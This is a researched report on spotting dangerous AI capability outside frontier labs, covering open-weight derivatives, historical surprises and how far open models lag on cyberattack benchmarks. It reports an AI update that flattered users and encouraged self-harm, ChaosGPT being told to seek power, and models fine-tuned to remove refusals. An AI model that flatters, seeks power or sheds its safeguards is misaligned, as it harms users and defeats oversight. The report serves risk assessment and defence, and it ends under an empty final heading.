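# Early warning signs of dangerous AI capability emerging outside the frontier labs

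## What an early warning is and where capability can appear

An early warning sign of dangerous AI capability is evidence, available before widespread harm occurs, that an AI system can do something that could contribute to severe harm. Examples include building working attacks on software, helping with biological weapons work, and spreading copies of itself to other computers. Most of the search for such evidence happens at frontier labs, the few companies that train the most capable models at a given time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The labs and some government institutes test these models around release. Similarly, some laws impose duties only for models trained with more than a set amount of computation, known as a compute threshold.

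None of this covers what other people later make from the same technology. Small actors, such as hobbyists, academic groups, start-ups and criminal crews, have far less money and computing power than a frontier lab, but they can retrain a published model, build new software around one, or train a small model to imitate a large one. The result may do things that nobody tested for, or things the labs know well but without the safeguards they added.

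### Five terms

An AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that its developer adjusts during training. The developer of a closed model keeps the file private and lets users send in requests. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, after which anyone can download, run and change it. A clinic might run one on its own computer to summarise patients' letters, so that no records leave the building. People often call such models open source, though most releases omit the training data and much of the code.

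Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. For example, a law firm might fine-tune a downloaded model on its old contracts until it drafts in the firm's style. Fine-tuning is part of post-training, which is all training after the first large run on general data. A fine-tuned model is called a derivative, as is a model made by merging two others, compressing one, or editing its weights directly.

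A scaffold, or harness, is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or other models to work with. For example, a language model that can only write about flights to Lisbon on its own can book a flight there when given a browser, a calendar and somewhere to keep notes. The scaffold doesn't change the model's weights, so a test of the bare model would have missed this ability.

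Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. For example, a retailer might save fifty thousand good answers that customers got from a large, expensive model, then train a small, cheap model on them to run the help desk. The retailer doesn't need access to the large model's weights.

Elicitation is the work testers do to draw out the most a model can do. A chatbot given one try at a hard arithmetic puzzle may fail, but the same model may pass if it can write out its steps, use a calculator and try ten times. A low score can therefore mean that the model is weak or that the testers put too little effort into elicitation.

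### What the labs test, and on which version

Frontier evaluations are tests for dangerous capability that a lab or government institute runs on a leading model around its release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights but have different safeguards, describes tests for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattack, and autonomy. Autonomy here chiefly means whether the model could act covertly against its overseers or greatly speed up research in fields such as AI. Some tests ran automatically. In others, specialists in biological and chemical defence tried to get as much dangerous help from the model as they could, then scored what it gave them.

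Anthropic tested several snapshots of the model during training and based its final judgement on the version it meant to release and the trend leading up to it. As a form of elicitation, it used an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot for the expert sessions and several automated biology tests. This snapshot lacked the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests. The ordinary version tends to refuse such questions, and on a test a refusal looks the same as an inability.

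A developer can confirm that a model has a dangerous capability very close to its release. In August 2026, OpenAI said that preliminary results for an unreleased model kept it from ruling out "Critical", a level on its cybersecurity scale that no earlier model had reached. One way for a model to reach this level is to find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them with no person involved. On 3 September, in its *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced the model's release and said it was the company's first to reach Critical. OpenAI wrote that Astra can do these things "with the right tools and access", so the finding applies to the model combined with those tools and that access.

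Each such result holds only for the weights, tools and amount of elicitation tested. If somebody later fine-tunes the model, the lab's result no longer describes the version that person is running. In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute concluded that auditors of open-weight models who can only send inputs and read outputs cannot assess the risks that come from modifying the model.

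Tse, Galeev and colleagues built their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) around this difficulty. They wrote it for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models. They argue that a developer should judge an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced outsider could extract from the weights through fine-tuning. Ordinary testing gives only a lower bound on that worst case. They also want developers to test again after any material change in the training data, the tools or how the model is released. This is sensible advice for developers, but someone who downloads the model may never hear of it.

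Developers don't fully control closed models either. Customers build scaffolds around them, other companies distil from their answers, and Tse and colleagues point out that the fine-tuning services some developers sell can override a hosted model's safety training. But a developer can withdraw a closed model when someone finds a problem. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and restored the old version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, because nobody can reliably stop people from using and sharing the copies they already hold.

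### Three kinds of surprise

News of a dangerous AI system can mean quite different things, and people often run them together.

An early warning may concern a new capability, one that no leading model has shown. For example, a hobbyist might build a scaffold that lets an older model complete a task that every lab's model had failed. No lab would have published a result for that ability, and defenders would have had no reason to prepare. The signs to look for are in performance, such as a sudden jump on a hard test or a finished piece of work beyond anything that published models have managed. Someone competent then has to reproduce the result, because a single demonstration may owe more to luck or undisclosed human help than to the model.

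The capability can also be one that the labs have already measured and guarded with refusals, filters and account checks, but that an open-weight model now matches without those safeguards. For example, *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) says that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. In such cases, the labs' own results show which capabilities to expect, and the lag, the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed one, suggests roughly when.

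In this case, a derivative model whose maker advertises that it refuses nothing is a weak warning sign. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, so one more adds almost no information. A watcher learns far more from the ability of the underlying model, because the same upload matters much more when that model can build working exploits than when it is mediocre.

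An old, unguarded capability can also suddenly become cheap. Perhaps only a few groups had the hardware or skill to use it, and then the price falls to what a teenager can afford. Prices do fall quickly. Anthropic reports that its new model matched or beat its predecessor, Fable 5, at roughly half the cost per task on tests of agentic coding, in which the model programs by itself. A capability test would miss this kind of change because the score stays the same. The signs are instead in the cost per task, the size of computer the model needs, the number of downloads, and the appearance of packages that people with no training can install.

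In all three cases the comparison is with what people could already get. Tse and colleagues use the term "marginal risk" for the amount a release adds over existing tools and models. They say an open-weight model that only repeats what is cheap and easy to find elsewhere adds very little. They also caution that small additions, each acceptable on its own, can accumulate into a large one, which matters to anyone watching over several years.

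### How much time a sign gives

A sign is worth having if it leaves time to do something. Usable warning time puts a number on that:

usable warning time = (date of wide misuse − date someone first sees the sign) − time to verify − time to act

In a hypothetical case, a volunteer notices on day 0 that a derivative can break into a common office program, and wide misuse begins on day 150. Testers need 20 days to confirm the finding, and the software's maker needs another 90 to write a fix and get it onto most machines. That leaves 40 days to spare (150 − 20 − 90). If the volunteer had noticed on day 60, the fix would have been in place 20 days too late (90 − 20 − 90 = −20), even though the volunteer was right and reported the finding three months before the attacks began.

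The formula assumes that people finish verifying before they act. If the software's maker starts on the fix while the testers are still checking, the 20 days of checking overlap with the 90 days of fixing, and the first volunteer's margin grows from 40 days to 60. But some of that work is wasted whenever the alarm proves false. The formula also depends on the date of wide misuse, which can only be estimated in advance, so the usable warning time is no more accurate than that estimate.

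A good sign comes early, is rarely wrong, and gives someone something to act on, but these qualities conflict. Leading signs appear before harm, while lagging signs appear only once harm has begun and are generally more certain. A company whose network an AI agent has just broken into has strong evidence of what the agent can do. A boast on a forum comes months sooner but is usually much weaker evidence.

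It is hard to make a warning sign that is "rarely wrong", because dangerous models are much rarer than harmless ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people publish 1,000 derivatives in a month and five of them are dangerous. A screening test catches all five and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others. That makes about 20 false alarms, so only one alarm in five is real. Even with a test this accurate, a person checking the alarms would spend most of their time on false ones, and might stop looking closely after a few months.

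Once a model's weights are public, nobody can recall them, but a hosting site can slow a derivative's spread by taking it down, and a software maker can repair the flaw that the model exploits. Tse and colleagues use the term "yellow line" for an early-warning indicator that should lead a developer to strengthen its safety measures. It comes before a "red line", an outcome they consider unacceptable. They write that if an open-weight model is found to be over the red line after release, the response has to come from the hosts, deployers and defenders around it. A useful warning therefore includes the ability and the likely target as well as the model.

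### Who can do what

The number of people able to exploit a model depends on how much work it takes. Tse and colleagues divide the relevant actors into four tiers.

| Tier | What they can do |
|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Run a model as they find it, with ready-made software and published tricks for getting around refusals; they do not change the weights |
| Skilled developers | Fine-tune or edit a model with public tools and the computing power of a single machine |
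| Professional teams | Fine-tune a whole model, edit it, build agents around it and tune the complete system |
| Well-resourced actors | Draw on expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to those of a model developer |

The framework's main point about the tiers in the table is that they interact. A professional or well-resourced team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result, and ordinary users can then download and run it, even if the tools for removing safeguards are still too difficult for them. The number of teams able to remove safeguards is therefore a poor guide to how many people will end up with the modified model, because one team willing to publish it is enough to supply them.

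Tse and colleagues observe elsewhere in the framework that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. A derivative stripped of its safeguards is as large as the original, so most people who download it cannot run it on their own hardware. This limit weakens when somebody compresses the model or distils it into a smaller one, because the unguarded capability then takes less computing power to run. The release of a small version therefore deserves as much attention as that of the large one.

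Once people run a model's weights on their own machines, the original developer has no accounts to check or requests to read, so it must rely on indirect evidence.

### What open weights are good for

Open weights also bring large benefits, which any response to a warning has to take into account. Tse and colleagues name four. First, outsiders can check a developer's claims about its model. Second, researchers can study a model's internals, which some safety work requires and a closed service does not allow. Casper and colleagues note that the release of R1 by the Chinese company DeepSeek made independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier. Third, more people can adapt AI to their own needs, including speakers of languages that the big developers neglect and organisations that must keep their data on the premises. Fourth, power over the technology spreads beyond a few companies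 and countries. Security teams also benefit because they can run and alter a model on their own systems when they look for flaws or respond to an attack.

Z.AI has a commercial interest in claiming those benefits. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, which has no such interest, credit open weights with similar benefits: more transparency, wider testing by outsiders and a less concentrated market.

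How much evidence a response needs therefore depends on how much it would take away from legitimate users. A fairly weak sign may justify asking a hosting site to remove one derivative that its maker advertises as free of safeguards, because legitimate users would lose little. Pressing a developer to withhold a whole model would keep it from clinics, law firms and university laboratories as well as criminals, so that requires good evidence of what the model would add beyond those already free to download.

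## Past surprises from small groups, and what was visible beforehand

Between 2017 and 2026, small actors several times did something with AI that surprised official bodies or experts in the field. Five of those cases show how early the first signs appeared and who saw them. Two false alarms from the same years are just as useful, because they looked much like real cases at the time. Some of the cases involve harmless hobbies, such as old video games and historical ciphers, but are worth studying because nearly everything happened in public.

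### Face-swapping videos, 2017

In autumn 2017 an anonymous Reddit user called "deepfakes" began posting pornographic videos in which he had swapped the performers' faces for those of famous actresses. He told Samantha Cole, a reporter at the technology site Motherboard, that he had used free machine-learning software and pictures from image searches and YouTube. He was a programmer rather than a researcher, and the method needed only a home computer with a good graphics card.

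Most people first heard of the videos from Cole's article of 11 December 2017. By the end of January another user had packaged the method as FakeApp, a desktop program for people who couldn't write code. Reddit closed the forum, which had about 90,000 subscribers, on 7 February 2018, 58 days after the article. Virginia's law on intimate images did not cover fakes until July 2019, and the US Congress did not pass a national law, the Take It Down Act, until 2025.

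The surprise was that an old capability without safeguards had become cheap. In 2016 Justus Thies and colleagues had shown Face2Face, a program that transferred one person's expressions onto another's face in live video. In July 2017 researchers at the University of Washington made a convincing video of Barack Obama speaking. Anyone following this work could have guessed that home users would soon manage something similar. It was harder to guess that the first victims would be actresses, since much of the public worry was about fake speeches by politicians.

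### A toxicity filter in reverse, 2022

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (March 2022) describes an experiment by Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, two of whom worked at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug discovery company. The company's software proposes drug molecules, scores each one with models that predict its properties, and uses the scores to guide its next proposals. It normally rewards predicted medical benefit and penalises predicted toxicity, but for the experiment the team made it reward predicted toxicity instead. In under six hours on the company's own server, it produced about 40,000 molecules that scored above the team's threshold.

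The list included known chemical warfare agents that were absent from the training data, so the scores evidently had some predictive value. But they were only predictions, and the team neither made any of the molecules nor assessed whether anyone could. An unknown share would probably be harmless, unstable or impossible to produce, and an attacker would still need materials, skill and a laboratory. The experiment showed that coming up with candidates, an early step, had become easy.

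In this case an official body was looking into misuse before the public learned of the experiment. Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss government institute for protection against chemical and other weapons, had invited the company to a conference on how new technology might be misused, and the team ran the experiment to prepare for it. The international body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons held a global conference on AI in October 2024, two and a half years after the paper was published.

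The case fits none of the three kinds of surprise neatly. Drug companies already had molecule generators and toxicity models, both unguarded and fairly cheap, and only the purpose was new. The researchers admitted that they had worked in the field for years without thinking of it, and anyone tracking only performance and price would have missed it too.

### The LLaMA leak, 2023

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. On 3 March somebody posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan. A week later Georgi Gerganov, a programmer working on his own, published llama.cpp, which ran the smallest LLaMA model on an ordinary laptop. Three days later, a group at Stanford University announced Alpaca, a version that followed instructions. The group spent less than $600 in total to generate 52,000 examples with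 one of OpenAI's models and fine-tune the smallest LLaMA model on them.

Gerganov's main saving came from storing each weight less precisely. The smallest model has about 7 billion weights, which take up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each, too much for many laptops, but only about 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits each. This technique, called quantisation, was already well known. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023) lists work from 2022 that let the same hardware run models two to three times larger, and a 2021 method that cut the number of weights to adjust in fine-tuning by a factor of about ten thousand. Meta's paper had also reported that a LLaMA model small enough for a single graphics processor beat the much larger GPT-3 on most tests. Everything needed except the weights was therefore already public.

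Programmers noticed the leak within hours. The first prominent official reaction in the United States came 95 days after the leak, on 6 June, when two senators wrote to Meta's chief executive to ask how it had happened. By then people had made and shared many derivatives of the model.

The leak gave everyone an ability that the leading labs already sold with refusals and account checks, and llama.cpp then made it cheap to use. But early reports exaggerated how close the copies came to the originals. In a small blind test against OpenAI's model, Alpaca's makers preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times to 89. Chan and colleagues cite critics who argued that this kind of training mostly improves the style of answers and does little for their accuracy. Alpaca was good evidence that imitation was cheap, but weaker evidence that a $600 model was as capable as the one it copied.

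### Rebuilding commercial games, 2025–26

Hobbyists decompile old video games, working back from the finished program to readable source code, to study, repair or alter them. In the strictest form, matching decompilation, the new code must compile into a program identical to the original byte for byte, as GambiConf's *Can LLMs Really Do Matching Decompilation?* explains. A computer can check this at once, but writing the code used to take teams of volunteers years.

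The first clear sign was a chart on the website decomp.dev, which tracked the progress of Chris Lewis, a hobbyist decompiling the 1999 Nintendo game *Snowboard Kids 2*. Between 3 September and 17 November 2025 he went from 20 to 25 per cent of the code. He then switched to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and a script that gave it one function at a time, starting with the simplest. By 2 December he had reached 45 per cent. His pace had risen from 0.07 to about 1.3 percentage points a day, roughly a twentyfold increase, although doing the simplest functions first makes the speed-up look larger. Lewis says in *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude* that he could leave the model working unattended for more than eight hours. Willison (2025), a programmer with a widely read blog, drew attention to the chart on 6 December.

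In *The Long Tail of LLM-Assisted Decompilation*, Lewis reports that he decompiled about 75 per cent of Snowboard Kids 2 and then stalled, "perhaps for good". He later announced in *Snowboard Kids 2 is 100% Decompiled* that he had finished.

Ten months after Willison's post, the same thing was happening across the hobby. On 13 October 2026, *The Vibe-Coders Have Come For Nintendo, And Obviously This Won't End Well* (Parker, 2026) reported that AI-assisted versions of Nintendo games were appearing online. Two days later decomp.dev, a game decompilation site, announced that it was winding down. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) quotes its pseudonymous administrator, Encounter, who wrote that anyone with an AI subscription could now produce a basic working version of a game for a new platform. The site hid its public list and refused new entries but went on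 tracking existing projects, according to *decomp.dev Disables Its Public Index as AI-Assisted Ports Strain the Community* (Kicevski, 2026). VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026) reports that Encounter objected mainly to people who copied volunteers' unfinished projects, completed them with AI and gave little back, rather than to AI itself.

The main harm was to the hobby and to copyright, so any response fell to rights holders rather than to AI safety institutes. People could already work out what a finished program does, but it suddenly took much less effort. This matters beyond games because people who look for security flaws in closed software need the same ability.

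### Old ciphers, autumn 2026

*Solving Historical Ciphers with AI* (Antal, Pavuk and Zajac, June 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the older GPT-4o on encrypted postcards. The models solved selected examples, but most of the postcards used simple ciphers that replace each letter with a symbol. Nothing in that result suggested that hard ciphers would start to be solved within three months.

A better sign came on 31 August. *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich* (Jaff, 2026), published by the model-testing company Vals AI, describes months of failed attempts to get other leading models to solve an important historical cipher. Claude Fable 5.1 then chose and solved one from 1653 in 44 minutes. The cipher has two lines of 32 numbers and comes at the end of a text with 32 numbered petitions. Each number picks out a word in the matching petition, and the first letters of those words spell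 a rhyming prayer for King Charles II.

On 15 September, twelve days after the release of GPT-6 Astra, an amateur named Carter Leffer sent the Enigma historian Frode Weierud the model's solution to a German army message from 1941 that people had been trying to break since 2005. *The MVUEH Break* (Weierud, 2026) recounts that Leffer had only asked the model to see whether it could break any of the unsolved messages on Weierud's website. The model picked a promising one, guessed that it resembled another message from the same day, wrote its own Enigma simulator and found the key. This took two days, and Weierud thinks a human researcher would have needed weeks or even months.

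Many more solutions followed. *GPT-6 Astra Solves a WWI German Radio Cipher* (prinz, 2026) reported one on 17 September. Netzwoche's *Von Nazi-Spionen bis zum Zodiac-Killer* (2026) describes how Eren Bozbulut, a 22-year-old security researcher, used AI models to read five messages from a German wartime agent. The key came from an 1893 Dutch prayer book. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’* (2026) describes how Carter Church, an AI engineer, decoded a letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Church said he had needed to learn "very little" about codebreaking. In the same article, Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps a well-known list of unsolved ciphers, said people had used AI to crack most of the list since mid-September.

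Hobbyists and historians noticed first, and no official body had a reason to respond. Some of the ciphers had received little attention, and those had only become easier to break. The Enigma message is better evidence of a new capability, because skilled people had worked on it for years and failed. These results involve only old ciphers and are not evidence about modern encryption.

### Two alarms that came to little

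On 30 March 2023 Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer, released Auto-GPT, a scaffold that let OpenAI's GPT-4 work towards a goal by itself. The model wrote a plan, carried out a step using web searches or files, and used the result to choose the next one. The software was free, but users paid OpenAI for each request. Within about a month more than 100,000 people had bookmarked the project on the code-sharing site GitHub, and commentators predicted that machines would soon run businesses alone.

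On 5 April an anonymous user posted a video of ChaosGPT, a copy of Auto-GPT instructed to destroy humanity and gain power. The program searched the web for information on nuclear weapons, tried to recruit another AI model, which refused, and posted threats on Twitter, but got no further. If it had succeeded, it would have demonstrated a new capability of the most serious kind. Newspapers around the world covered the episode.

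Ordinary users soon found that Auto-GPT got stuck in loops, forgot what it had done and ran up large bills. Han Xiao, an AI entrepreneur, calculated that a 50-step task would cost about $14.40. In November 2023 a team from Meta, Hugging Face and elsewhere published GAIA, a set of practical questions that people answered correctly 92 per cent of the time. Auto-GPT got a few of the easiest questions right and almost none of the rest.

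There was good reason for doubt before Richards released anything. OpenAI's mid-March report on GPT-4 included tests by an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, which had found an early version ineffective at copying itself and gathering resources. A more capable scaffold might have changed that result, but the tests were direct evidence about the ability people feared, while the number of bookmarks measured only interest. The alarm was premature but not absurd, since hobbyist agents did become useful later, with projects such as OpenClaw in 2026.

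The other feared capability was automated propaganda. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fluent paragraphs, and held back the full version because it worried about fake news and spam. That August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates, published a replica they had trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI released the full model in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In May 2024 it reported that it had shut down five covert influence campaigns that used its much better models, and that none had gained a meaningfully larger audience by using them.

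People had feared that cheap generated text would change many minds, but the text became cheap without having that effect. Three days after the LLaMA leak, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave a likely reason: the expensive part of a propaganda campaign had always been getting people to read and believe false stories, not writing them. It is worth asking of any new warning whether the model removes the hard step or only an easy one.

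### How the cases compare

| Case | First public sign | What followed | Official response | Kind of surprise | Automatic check of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face swaps | Reddit posts, autumn 2017 | Program for non-programmers by January 2018 | First state law, July 2019 | Cheap | None |
| Toxic molecules | Paper, March 2022 | No reported weapon | Official body prompted the work | New purpose | Predicted score only |
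| LLaMA | Leak, 3 March 2023 | Laptop version in 7 days, Alpaca in 10 | Senators' letter after 95 days | Unguarded, then cheap | None for most uses |
| Games | Progress chart, December 2025 | Many AI-made versions by October 2026 | None known | Cheap | Exact |
| Ciphers | Solution, 31 August 2026 | Most of one list by mid-October | None known | Part cheap, part new | Usually strong |
| Auto-GPT | Release, 30 March 2023 | Little of use, no serious harm | None needed | Would have been new | None |
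| GPT-2 | Announcement, February 2019 | Public copy in six months, little misuse | None needed | Would have been new | None |

In the first four cases, somebody already had the ability, and the surprise was mostly about its cost, who had access to it or why they used it. The ciphers are a partial exception. Both false alarms were about abilities that no one had yet shown. This suggests giving more weight to a report that a known ability has become easy than to a report of a new one, at least until someone reproduces the new result.

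Raw capability still mattered in the two recent cases. Lewis's progress jumped after he changed both his model and his method, and Jaff had failed for months with other models. Small actors found the uses, but they did so with new closed models that anyone could rent. A watcher could therefore keep a list of harmless tasks that resemble dangerous ones and that current models fail, and retry them after every major release. This would have detected the change in codebreaking within days.

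Agents seem to have an advantage on tasks with an automatic check, because they can retry the steps they get wrong. Suppose an agent has to complete 50 steps and gets each one right 95 per cent of the time. If it can't detect its mistakes, it finishes correctly about 8 per cent of the time (0.95^50). If a check catches every error and the agent can try each step up to three times, a step fails once in 8,000 (0.05^3), assuming the tries are independent, and the agent finishes correctly more than 99 per cent of the time. The real gain is smaller, because a model often repeats the same mistake. Auto-GPT had no dependable check like this.

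TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* also says that AI alone didn't cause the wave of rebuilt software, and that having an answer to check against was essential. In *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, Breen's (2026) first criterion for a historical problem suited to AI is that a solution can be clearly proved or disproved. Lewis's finished project fits this too. Every function matches the original, but much of the code still needs better names and documentation, which automatic tests can't assess.

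The pattern has exceptions. The face swaps came first, and people judged them by eye. Jaff had told the model to avoid ciphers with many plausible answers, so its success on a checkable one partly reflects that choice. Tomokiyo thinks the remaining ciphers are hard because there is less relevant data, which is a separate obstacle. The safest reading is that a good check speeds up progress once a model can roughly do the task. That is more worrying for cyberattacks, where an attacker often sees at once whether an attempt has worked, than for biological weapons, where testing is slow and dangerous.

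A good way to check a result also helps the people assessing a warning. Weierud could confirm the Enigma solution as soon as he saw it. Jaff's case took longer to verify because the model had also offered a solution to a second, longer cipher by the same author, with nine letters it couldn't read. *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* (Schneier, 2026) mentioned the first result, and on 10 September readers of Schneier's security blog were still asking whether the method reproduced the longer message from a physical copy of the 1652 book.

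Seven cases can't show how often warnings come true, because people are more likely to remember the ones that did. If a watcher had recorded 100 worrying signs since 2017 and five had led to something real, the true rate would be 5 per cent. Someone who remembered only those five and the two most famous failures would think it was 71 per cent (5 ÷ 7). Hindsight also makes early signs look clearer than they were. The research behind llama.cpp looks like an obvious clue now, but at the time it was a handful of papers among thousands. All seven cases also became public, whereas a criminal group with a useful new tool has good reason to keep it secret.

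The remedy is to record each warning when it appears, with the date and what would show it to be wrong, and to keep warnings that prove false on the list. The list should also include predictions that a capability will not arrive. Lewis knew his project better than anyone, and his guess that it had stalled for good was reasonable but wrong.

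## How long open-weight models take to catch up

Estimates from 2026 put open-weight models about two to ten months behind closed ones. Much of that spread comes from differences in what researchers tested and how they calculated the lag, so it helps to know the method behind a figure before planning around it.

### The calculation

Take an open-weight model that came out on date D and scored S on some test. Then find T, the earliest date on which a closed model scored at least S:

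lag = D − T

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) measures the lag using the Intelligence Index, a combined score from many tests that the company Artificial Analysis publishes. Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, scored 51. The first closed model to do as well was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released on 5 March, so the lag was 103 days, or 3.4 months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released on 24 April, matched Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, released on 17 February, a lag of 66 days, or 2.2 months.

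Researchers can measure the lag only for levels that open-weight models have already reached. When GLM-5.2 scored 51, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. Nobody could yet say how long an open-weight model would take to reach 60, which is what a defender most wants to know. Estimating this from past lags assumes that the next gap will take about as long to close as the last one.

The figure also depends on the date on which it is measured. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a related index designed for comparisons over time. He found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December no open-weight model had beaten it, so the figure had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

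### Estimates of general ability

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been clearly better. The average lag was four months, and the average gap was 8 index points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated an average lag of three months and an average gap of about 7 points.

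The "not clearly better" standard is generous to open-weight models. Epoch recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the test results, and counted the open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. If Epoch had required the open-weight model's main score to be higher, the average catch-up time would have been six months.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, also arrived at about six months for one model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released on 11 December 2025. CAISI's method comes from research on school exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model's chance of success is

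p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results. It plots ability on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points above it should solve it 10 times in 11.

Trends in the lag are even less certain than the lag itself. In June 2026, *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026) extrapolated from past lags on the Intelligence Index that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin, who founded the AI company Doubleword, doubted that result because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months. He was right to doubt it, since Raschka's count stood at 93 days on that date.

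Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, give a reason to distrust such lines. They argue that it is a mistake to measure all past models with one set of benchmarks, because every benchmark belongs to a particular era. Most models from 2023 score near the bottom of a test that is hard enough for 2026, and small chance differences there can change their order and therefore the estimated lag.

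### Estimates for cyberattack

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in the skills needed to attack computer systems. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The lower end of the new range comes from 70 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen of them suit a technical person with little security experience, and eight would normally need an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

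The upper end comes from simulated networks, mainly one called The Last Ones, in which a model must carry out a 32-step attack across about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, getting about as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill to attack the next machine or because it loses track of a long plan.

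The open-weight models were also cheaper. One run on a simulated network used up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. At the developers' advertised prices, that cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On narrow tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4 Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost about 45 times as much per task ($12.50 compared with $0.28). V4 Pro was weaker on the simulated network, but an attacker could afford many more attempts with it on tasks within its ability.

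Epoch's separate cyber index combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can exploit a known flaw. On this index, open-weight models were six to seven months behind in October 2026 (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, compared with 157 for GPT-5.4 from March and 162 for GPT-5.5 from April, while the leading closed models had reached 171 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). That gap is measured back from October, but Cloutier and colleagues had already discussed GLM-5.3 in August, so some of the six to seven months probably passed after its release. Mantell and Stewart also warn that some scores are based on only a few tests.

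For GLM-5.2 alone, the answer varies by a factor of two:

| Measure | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4, 5 March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, cyberattack | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | 4.3 months |
| AISI, narrow cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | 4.3 months |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2, 11 December 2025 | 6.1 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | 6.7 months |

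A stronger open-weight model, Kimi K3, appeared within weeks. Moonshot AI launched it on 16 July and promised to release the weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models.

The two institutes also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, making the target run any code the attacker likes. The best models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

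Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts, which these averages do not show. If its true success rate were 10 per cent, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9^10). But one success is weak evidence for that rate, and the simulated network has no defenders to notice the failed attempts.

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, describes a further advance by Moonshot's next model, tested on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro 148 days after Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June, a lag of nearly five months. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held". But closed models had made some of their largest advances in spring 2026, so open-weight models with the same lag now make a far more capable attack tool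 publicly available.

### Why the estimates disagree

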